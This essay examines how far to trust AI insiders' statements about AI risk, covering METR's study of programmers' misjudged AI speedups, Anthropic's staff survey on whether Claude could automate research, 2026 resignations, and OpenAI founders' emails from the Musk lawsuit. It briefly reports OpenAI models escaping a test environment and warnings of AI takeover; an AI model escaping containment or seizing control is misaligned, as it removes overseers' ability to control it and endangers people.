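The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent, a difference of 39 percentage points from the actual result (Dubach 2026). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the programmer remembered it taking about 80.

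METR's range of plausible values for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, which only just excludes no effect. The 20 percent saving that the programmers estimated is well outside that range, so their misjudgement is much better established than the size of the slowdown.

METR had also asked specialists to predict the result. Those in economics expected AI to save 39 percent of the time, and those in machine learning expected 38 percent. The programmers made the same kind of error as these specialists, who hadn't done the tasks. Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted this, since the common assumption in 2025 was that AI makes programming faster.

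These open-source programmers had no evident stake in the answer, but they still overestimated how much AI sped them up. So if an OpenAI engineer says that the company's model has doubled her output, and she turns out to be wrong, her error alone isn't evidence that money biased her. The programmers' error is still a reason for caution about the laboratory staff in Field's interviews who cited first-hand experience, because daily use didn't give the programmers an accurate idea of something as simple as their own speed.

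METR ran a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger.

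The main problem is that many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. For example, if five programmers save half their time with AI and five save nothing, the average saving is 25 percent. If four of the five who benefit stay away, the average for the remaining six falls to about 8 percent, even though the tools are just as good. Participants can also hold back tasks they would dread doing by hand. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once.

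A programmer who felt faster with AI in both years was probably wrong in early 2025 and may well have been right in 2026. If programmers feel faster whether or not the tool helps, the feeling isn't evidence that it does.

### Asking staff whether Claude could do their jobs

Before releasing a model, Anthropic has to judge whether it could automate AI research, which the company's safety policy treats as dangerous. Anthropic has used its employees' impressions for this purpose as well as to measure productivity. It publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on a staff survey, and Anthropic had surveyed staff earlier in 2025 about their use of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

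By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule anything out. The company therefore came to rely mainly on the survey, which recorded the opinions of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. At first, eleven participants chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five didn't. Anthropic then asked the five what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants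 believed the model met the threshold.

METR found that this wasn't quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question again, though Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

The follow-up can make the count too low even if every conversation was fair. Suppose 100 employees answer a similar question, 30 of them think the model could do the job, and one in ten people on each side misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three of the 30 say no by mistake, and seven of the other 70 say yes by mistake, so 34 people say yes. If the company contacts only those 34, it corrects the seven mistaken yes answers but misses the three mistaken no answers, and the count falls to 27, below the true figure of 30.

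METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people may be more willing to give a reassuring answer to a colleague than on a form. Contacting a random sample drawn from all 16 would have avoided the problem.

Its other objections concern the questionnaire:

- The answers were too coarse. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have looked just as reassuring as if they had all put it at zero. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people write in a number.
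- The title and introduction told staff that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy. A heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen people is a small sample. Anthropic managed to get answers from 132 engineers and researchers when it surveyed staff about how they use Claude in their work.
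- METR's own experiment had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work. The staff who used Opus 4.6 don't seem to have agreed about it either. A reader of the AI 2027 grading notes that their estimates of how much it sped them up ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

The last objection complicates METR's case as well as Anthropic's. The programmers in METR's experiment overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, they overrated Opus 4.6, and the real situation is more reassuring than the survey suggests. The survey's wording and the follow-up have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no simple way to correct the result.

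A critic might add that the respondents have a stake in the result, because a finding that the model was dangerous could bring costly safeguards or delay a product that their shares depend on. METR doesn't make this objection. Anthropic's account of the follow-up, if correct, would answer part of it, since people who misread a question didn't change their answers to please anyone. Staff might also be tempted to overstate the model's abilities, out of pride in their work and because a model that could replace a researcher would be a commercial triumph.

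Giving experienced outsiders the same model and the same question would be a good way to test whether the staff's stake affected their answers. If the outsiders agreed with the staff, the stake probably made little difference. METR could do this, although it is not entirely independent of Anthropic either. Its confidentiality agreement let Anthropic veto publication of its review, but Anthropic removed nothing.

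The survey question was also a forecast, because it concerned the next three months. So far the sceptical majority appears to have been right. METR's later tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and people had used the model for months without a credible report of it doing so. METR therefore agrees with Anthropic that the risk from this model was very low, but doesn't think the survey was an adequate reason to believe so.

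### Right for a different reason

Checking a forecast against the result tests what people believe, and checking a series of forecasts also tests how they change their minds. These checks test people's reasons only indirectly, because different reasons can lead to the same forecast. One reader who commented on the olympiad forecasts said he would take Yudkowsky's side, but probably on other grounds. Both were right about the medal, so we can't tell from the result whose grounds were better. After the result came in, another reader admitted losing track of which views of AI had produced the disagreement.

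The same reason can also lead to different forecasts. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But someone can expect AI to score very well on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Even if both predicted next year's scores perfectly, that would not settle their dispute about human-level AI.

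Forecasts test reasons better when forecasters say in advance which results would change their minds, as Christiano did in 2022. He wrote that an AI winning an olympiad gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and a sudden takeoff is a very rapid rise in AI abilities. A bronze or silver medal would not have changed either estimate.

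Researchers may have to wait until 2030 to check the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration, but they could already ask Christiano whether his estimates rose by about that much in July 2025.

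## Money, resignations and other acts at personal cost

A researcher usually loses nothing by answering a survey or recording a forecast, but resigning from a frontier laboratory can cost her a fortune. An act is a costly signal of a belief if most people who did not hold that belief would lose too much by doing it. To judge whether a resignation or a public warning is a costly signal, we have to know what the person stood to lose and gain.

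### What laboratory staff have at stake

Frontier laboratories pay their staff largely in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Employees come to own the shares in stages, and those who leave early lose the shares they don't yet own. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can usually sell only when it arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

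A year later, staff could hope for much more. Nolan reports that Anthropic was aiming to go public as early as mid-October 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Anyone holding shares in either company had a reason to dislike anything that might delay its listing.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to. The company then dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise.

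Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had left that April without signing. The New York Times put his vested shares at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OnLabor notes that he spoke out even though OpenAI had initially made his shares conditional. Barrabi reported him as saying that OpenAI and other companies had adopted the "move fast and break things" approach. Kokotajlo kept the shares because OpenAI changed its policy, but this hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, since he expected to lose them when he made his decision.

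### Joe Carlsmith and the shares he accepted

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk that AI systems will seek power, announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. A reader named Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares. Adam thought someone in such a job should make sure they don't stand to lose a huge sum if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe.

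Carlsmith agreed that there was a conflict of interest. Employees with influence lose money if they choose safety over sales, and could lose a great deal if the safe choice is to drop out of the race. The prospect of losing money might bias their judgement, or they might see clearly what is best for the world and still prefer what is best for shareholders. He thought that refusing the shares would do much to solve the problem, although a salary can create a similar conflict.

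Still, he didn't want to turn the money down casually. He could give it away, but he also mentioned using it for freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He decided to accept the shares for now, live so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose their value, and reconsider if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

Carlsmith's mention of his own comfort makes him more credible, because C. Wright Mills would have expected him to offer this audience only the charitable reason. But mentioning it doesn't protect him from bias, because knowing about the bias didn't help people avoid it in the bargaining experiments.

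Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that they couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is what Nisbett and Wilson found. The employee's better argument was that someone who cared much about the money would put more effort into avoiding tax. The employee also thought that colleagues and friends distort people's views far more than shares do, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily matters ten times as much. This may be right, but nobody has measured how these influences compare.

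Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to the same employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their holding, and one dollar for later staff, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, and the company makes its contribution in shares. Charities would then receive $20 million. If a safety decision lowers the share price by 10 percent, the charities lose $2 million and the employee loses $500,000. An employee who cares about those charities may therefore feel more pressure to protect the price than one who cares only about their own wealth.

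Whether owning shares makes a warning more or less credible depends on who hears it. Colleagues know a delay would cost them money, so an employee with shares who proposes one can point out that it would cost her too. Outsiders who think talk of extinction is good for business will trust her more if she owns no shares.

### What speaking out reveals

Suppose an observer thinks a researcher is equally likely to believe or not believe that AI could kill everyone. Suppose also that 60 percent of believers in her position would speak out, and that 10 percent of non-believers would too, perhaps because they had quarrelled with a manager. If she speaks out, the observer should multiply the even odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.1. The odds become 6 to 1, or an 86 percent probability that she believes it.

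If speaking out also brings rewards, more non-believers will do it. If 60 percent of believers and 40 percent of non-believers speak out, hearing the researcher do so multiplies the odds that she believes what she says by only 1.5, and the observer should raise their estimate from 50 percent to 60. She may be just as sincere, but the observer will find it harder to tell her apart from someone who isn't.

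Silence is also evidence. In the first case, 40 percent of believers and 90 percent of non-believers say nothing, so if someone keeps quiet, the observer should lower the probability that this person is a believer from 50 percent to 31. An exit agreement like OpenAI's removes most of this evidence. If fear of losing their shares leaves only 5 percent of believers and 1 percent of non-believers willing to talk, silence lowers the probability only to 49 percent. We can therefore learn very little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024.

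These figures are only about whether the researcher believes what she says. People have given up careers, and sometimes their lives, for false beliefs. To learn about the danger itself, the observer has to ask how much more likely researchers are to become convinced of it if it is real than if it isn't. Perhaps 30 percent would be convinced if it were real and 20 percent if it weren't. Someone who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the danger was real, and then learned for certain that the researcher was sincere, should raise that estimate only to about 14 percent.

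### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI. Much of the coverage, including *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), only relayed his post. The claim that he gave up shares comes from an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* the next day, and other outlets repeated it. Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there begin to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

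If Coxon's account is right, he could have waited two months and left with some of the money. Someone who only wanted to profit from a dramatic exit would probably have waited. But Mills doesn't say how much money was involved, and Coxon is the only source for the claim.

Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still stood to gain if talk of extinction makes AI companies more valuable, as critics claim. This objection is fairly weak, because his post accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which prints the thread in Turkish. Such a ban would presumably hurt OpenAI's share price badly.

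Attention was another possible reward. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon began a media tour on the day of his post, and he was on CNN the next evening, according to Zeteo. The post had more than 100 million views within days, but he had little reason to expect so many. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with similar posts by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Coxon's motive, like Kokotajlo's sacrifice, has to be judged by what he expected at the time.

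Lichtenberg suggests that the audience was more receptive this time because Americans had turned against data centres. He also describes how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was right.

His testimony is also narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also thought that people there sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify pressing on. According to Talking Points Memo, the AI critic Gary Marcus found Coxon's account of thinking inside the laboratories plausible but thought he exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon.

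Sharma and Alex Turner are harder to assess. Sharma worked on Anthropic's safeguards and warned that "the world is in peril", but his letter blamed a series of connected crises, not just AI. Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over concerns similar to Coxon's, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Neither Lichtenberg nor Novara Media reports what either man gave up. Mills notes that researchers who resigned from Google had often been there for years, so their shares had presumably vested.

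| Person | Act | Known or likely cost | Kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise silence | Put about $1.7 million in vested shares at risk | Kept the shares after OpenAI changed its policy |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both his employers | Salary, and shares two months from vesting | OpenAI shares and a vast audience |
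| Mrinank Sharma | Left Anthropic in February 2026 with a public warning | Salary; shares unknown | About 1 million views |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Salary; shares unknown | Unknown |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | Backed Coxon in public while working at Anthropic | Possible harm to their standing and to the company's listing | Their jobs |

Quitting over safety can also help a career, so people who resign for the same stated reason can make very different sacrifices. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the same month as Leike, after disputes over safety, and founded a company that investors valued at $32 billion a year later. Big Technology also counts jobs at groups that lobby against AI among the rewards open to whistleblowers. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google to speak freely, so he had less of a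 career to lose than Coxon.

Resignations can show that some people are sincere, but not what share of the staff agree with them. In 2025 Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns, according to OODA Loop, so the worry isn't confined to one or two people. But the companies employ thousands, and someone who leaves because she finds the talk of extinction silly has no reason to announce it.

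### Speaking out and keeping the job

Hubinger and Marks took a smaller risk than Coxon. They could have angered their employer and harmed a listing that was perhaps weeks away, but nobody is known to have punished them. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive talks about catastrophe himself, so employees may risk very little by saying such things.

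Part of Hubinger's post is still informative. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and a loyal employee would say that whether or not he believed it. But he also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. A loyal employee would be much less likely to volunteer this just before a stock market listing unless he thought it was true.

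Warning about AI doesn't always harm a person's relations with the companies, either. Paul Christiano, one of the two men who made the olympiad forecasts, wrote in September that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The Next Web reports this alongside OpenAI's announcement that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Outsiders can't tell from the appointment whether OpenAI takes the danger seriously or wants to keep critics close.

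Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". This fits what Jasmine Sun heard off the record. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* draws on conversations with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and reports that they were increasingly worried.

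This evidence is second-hand, and the people who confide in a worried colleague are probably not typical. An executive's private remarks to a journalist aren't proof of honesty either, since executives know journalists repeat things. Internal messages would be better evidence than either.

Far more people signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. The letter asked the United States government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signatories from frontier laboratories, and Lichtenberg names co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist among them.

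The number of signatories shows that support for pacing isn't confined to a few dissidents, but an employee took little risk by joining a thousand colleagues and some of her own bosses. In some teams, refusing may have been more awkward than signing. The signatories also appealed for common rules, so they weren't asking anyone to slow down alone. A signature is weak evidence of someone's p(doom), since she might sign because she fears extinction, because the escape had embarrassed the industry, or because she expects a slower pace to suit her company.

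The same considerations apply to the testimonies on the website frominside.ai. A testimony is better evidence of sincerity if its author gives their name and still has a job to lose.

### The insiders who laughed

Coxon wrote as though "the people building AI" all believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the staff who answered "Lol" to the BBC disagreed. According to Mesazhi's Albanian account of the report, they said predictions of extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated and short on detail.

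These accounts deserve the same scrutiny as the warnings. Staff who speak anonymously can't win fame or a book deal, and they don't risk their jobs. They therefore have two fewer reasons to be insincere, but they also gave up nothing by speaking. They may own shares and prefer to think that their work is harmless, or they may have looked at the arguments and found them weak.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta and one of two people who gave their names in the BBC's report, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a reason to doubt the warnings, though Hubinger, for one, doesn't claim this outcome is inevitable.

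Rishub Jain, who founded an AI safety research company after seven years at DeepMind, said people were joking about the headlines partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone was old. Staff at AI companies had not suddenly come to think so the previous week. He thought that experts had more nuanced views and that there were concrete risks to prevent, such as users or hackers getting around a model's safeguards. Someone who laughs at the headlines for Jain's reason may still think extinction is possible.

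The BBC's sceptics show that not everyone in the industry is afraid, but they don't contradict Coxon's claim that many senior people are. Both he and the BBC reported what they heard from people they could reach. Sceptics at a laboratory may also hide their opinions if they think their managers expect them to worry. An anonymous survey of a whole laboratory, using the dice or list method to protect each answer, would be a better guide than either account.

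### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Critics disagree about what the companies might gain from frightening people. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Others think the leading companies want rules that would keep out competitors. The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more cautious, saying in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the warnings may be, at least partly, a marketing strategy for some people.

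A company would frighten people to raise its value only if it expected to gain more than it lost. The September warnings had obvious drawbacks for the companies. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a law to pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes his proposal as a ban on models that exceed human capabilities, which the frontier laboratories hope to sell.

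Big Technology concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. But marketing can fail, so it matters more whether the companies could have foreseen the reaction, and they probably could have. In one survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64 percent of Americans said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. A company that needs permission to build more data centres takes a strange risk if it warns local residents that its product might kill them.

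The effect on OpenAI's listing is less clear. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reports that Altman told Fortune after Coxon's resignation that it would be unwise for the company to list in 2026, and gave growing concern about safety as the main reason. But Nolan had reported the day after the resignation that the listing was already slipping towards 2027, and Globes acknowledges that Coxon may only have prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole postponement as a cost of the warnings.

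Many companies that sell AI don't spread fear about it, which is some evidence against the idea that fear sells AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI arriving, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed such worries for years. A defender of the marketing explanation can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies that needed to excite investors and recruits, while Microsoft was selling software to cautious businesses.

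That answer can be tested against what happened in 2026. By then Altman and Amodei had softened their language about job losses, as Sun noted, and their audience had come to include ordinary investors, as well as pension funds wary of a regulatory backlash, according to ThePrint. If their talk of extinction were the same kind of pitch, they should have toned that down too. But shortly before the planned listing, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI systems could be capable of taking over the entire internet within a year. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that he says such things to raise the share price.

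It is weaker evidence against the idea that he wants rules to suit his company, because investors might welcome a law that slowed everyone else. Testing that would require comparing what Anthropic says in public with what it asks legislators for. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic also responded to its researchers' warnings by stressing that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That may have helped it appear careful as well as powerful.

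The explanation fits Coxon least well, since he had no Anthropic shares and attacked the company. Jones's complaint that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence is a separate issue. Jones was writing for Pull the Plug, a campaign that asks for donations.

### Does staying show disbelief?

Coxon mentioned in his thread that people often respond to the warnings by asking why those who give them are still building AI if they really believe what they say. Besides complaining about OpenAI's staff, he answered that people at Anthropic understand the danger but don't expect anyone else to act responsibly, so they think they must build it first. Marks gave much the same reason for why the companies continue, and added commercial pressure.

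People who believe in the danger might still stay at a lab, so staying doesn't show disbelief. A conscientious employee cares how much her own work changes the risk, and that change can be tiny or even favourable when the total risk is huge. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. An employee who thinks her safety research does that has a strong reason to stay, even if she puts the total risk at 50 percent. She has an equally strong reason to leave if she thinks her work speeds up the race and raises the risk by the same amount. Two people who sincerely hold the same p(doom) can therefore make opposite choices.

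People also do things they believe to be dangerous. Some doctors smoke, for example. Véliz compares AI executives with bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled largely with other people's money. She suspects that fortunes and bunkers make some executives feel safer than they are. Such an executive could sincerely believe that the technology may kill most people and still want the salary.

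A researcher who believes Hubinger's figure should still manage money fairly normally, so ordinary prudence is not a sign of disbelief either. The Irish Times asks whether it is still worth paying into a pension if there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by 2030. If nothing else changes, that chance makes the pension worth 10 percent less on average, which is little reason to stop saving.

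Staying at a lab is weak evidence that an employee doesn't believe their own warnings about AI risk. If 80 percent of those who believe their warnings and 95 percent of those who don't would stay in a given year, an observer who started out 50 percent confident that an employee was sincere should drop to about 46 percent after seeing them stay. The evidence would be stronger if the employee could easily leave, didn't work on safety and had no explanation of how staying helped.

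Coxon accepts that his former colleagues at Anthropic are sincere, but disputes their judgement. He calls it an arrogant gamble for a private company to enter the race, and says a company should do so only if it is extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. The reply that "we would do it more safely" is hard to test, because an employee can give it however badly things are going. She could make it testable by writing down, before the next training run, what would persuade her that her presence was making things worse. If that happened and she stayed, her colleagues would have good reason to doubt that her stated reason for being there was the real one.

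## Private documents and lobbying compared with public statements

When an executive tells the public one thing and colleagues or lawmakers another, there may be records of both statements. For a fair comparison, the two statements should come from the same person or company, concern the same question and date from about the same time. If they were made a year apart, the speaker may have changed their mind.

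Most of the private AI company documents that are now public came out through lawsuits, where each side publishes the lines that help it. Suppose an honest founder writes one sentence in every 1,000 messages that would look terrible in court. If the other side's lawyers can search 5,000 of his messages, they have a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, chance of finding at least one. A dishonest founder's messages would almost certainly contain one too, so the existence of a damning line is very weak evidence of dishonesty. To judge a particular public statement, we have to compare it with the line and read what came before and after the line.

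Private messages are also written for an audience. A founder who writes to a donor wants to keep the donor's support, so his email may be no more candid than a press release. Companies are even harder to judge than individuals, because their lobbyists, researchers and chief executive may disagree with one another.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015, as well as Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports his claim that they "stole a charity" by using his support for an altruistic project to build a business that would make them rich. OpenAI replied that he was suing to help xAI, his AI company. Many of the founders' emails became public during the dispute, and *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation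 on LessWrong, puts them in order.

The founders' emails are good evidence that they didn't invent their worries about AI for customers. Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, and neither man was addressing the public.

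Altman's email shows that, before he had an AI company to defend, he was already arguing that somebody would build AI anyway. He may still have chosen that argument because he thought it would appeal to Musk. Musk, for his part, says OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page didn't take safety seriously enough. A commenter beneath the compilation thinks Musk would have found another reason to step in himself if he and Page had never quarrelled. Musk's later demand for control of OpenAI is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

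The founders also knew that their ideals were useful. Musk said in 2017 that they must "not lose moral high ground", and a few months later Brockman called the moral high ground their biggest tool. They needed it to recruit, since they couldn't match their rivals' pay. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, but Facebook had verbally offered one OpenAI recruit about $1.25 million a year. Some recruits had evidently given up a lot of money to join, so the mission probably did matter to them.

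OpenAI's founders exaggerated the amount of money behind the project. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Musk told them to announce $1 billion instead "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI announced the larger figure that December. It eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Brockman had told potential donors by email that he was giving $100,000, but admitted under oath that he never did, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Musk may have meant his pledge when he made it ("This is real," he wrote), but he chose the figure for the impression it would make.

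The record on openness is more favourable to the founders. Fortune (2015) described OpenAI's manifesto as a plan for non-commercial research, and the launch announcement said it would encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

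In 2024 OpenAI used this exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to give everything away. Its post replaced the words about recruitment with an ellipsis, although it also attached the emails. Those words gave a self-interested reason for openness that the launch announcement had left out, which made the public explanation incomplete, though not false. But the founders were willing to tell a journalist about their reservations within four months of the launch. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term.

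### Brockman's notes

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control of it, though he expected his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email on behalf of himself and Brockman, questioning the motives of all four men. He wrote that Musk had said he didn't want absolute control but had shown that it was extremely important to him. He told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" He also wrote that he and Brockman had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't objected to Musk's terms earlier.

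Private documents rarely reveal motivated reasoning, but in this case two people wrote at the time that the prospect of money had affected their judgement. They could still be wrong about this, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest. They also had a reason to say it, since admitting one's own faults makes it easier to criticise a partner's.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A day later Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

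In his private notes from 6 November 2017, the most damaging papers in the case, Brockman wrote after breakfast with Sutskever that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him, and thought Musk would be right.

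Musk's lawyers quoted these lines as proof of a secret plan. In *The truth Elon left out*, a post of January 2026, OpenAI printed longer extracts beside the lines in Musk's filing. The passage it reproduces from the filing omits Sutskever's remark, in the same notes, that he could be happy in the "non-profit world". OpenAI also showed that the filing had misleadingly cut the notes of a call. The filing said Musk had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic, but in the notes he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of philanthropic company. OpenAI chose its own extracts too, so its version isn't neutral.

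OpenAI says that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and that they refused because accepting and then creating a for-profit would have been deceptive. On this account, the remark about lying shows a reluctance to deceive. That is a natural reading, because the sentence gives a reason for not making a promise. OpenAI adds that the two men had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a for-profit.

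Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should decide. In an order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk’s best evidence* (2026), she noted that Altman and Brockman had both given assurances about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018, and wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff made a stronger claim, saying her ruling confirmed substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

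The notes are the best evidence in the papers of insincerity, although they don't prove it. If Brockman told Musk after 6 November that he was committed to the nonprofit, he said something he had privately decided he couldn't honestly say. If he said only that they would try to raise money for the nonprofit and see how that went, he was being careful. Any insincerity would have been towards a business partner about the company's structure, and would not be evidence of whether Brockman believed what he said about AI.

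Brockman did care about money. In his 2017 journal he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and in May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In his deposition he called wealth a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered". At its launch, OpenAI had told the public that it did not need to generate a financial return. That statement described the nonprofit, not the hopes of the people in it, but few readers would have guessed from it that a co-founder would soon be aiming for a personal fortune.

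### Why Musk left, and what the court decided

Musk and OpenAI both gave the public a partial account of his departure from the board. In a February 2018 post about its donors, OpenAI said he was leaving to avoid a potential future conflict with Tesla, which was doing more AI work, and that he would continue to donate and advise. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported this explanation in Fortune.

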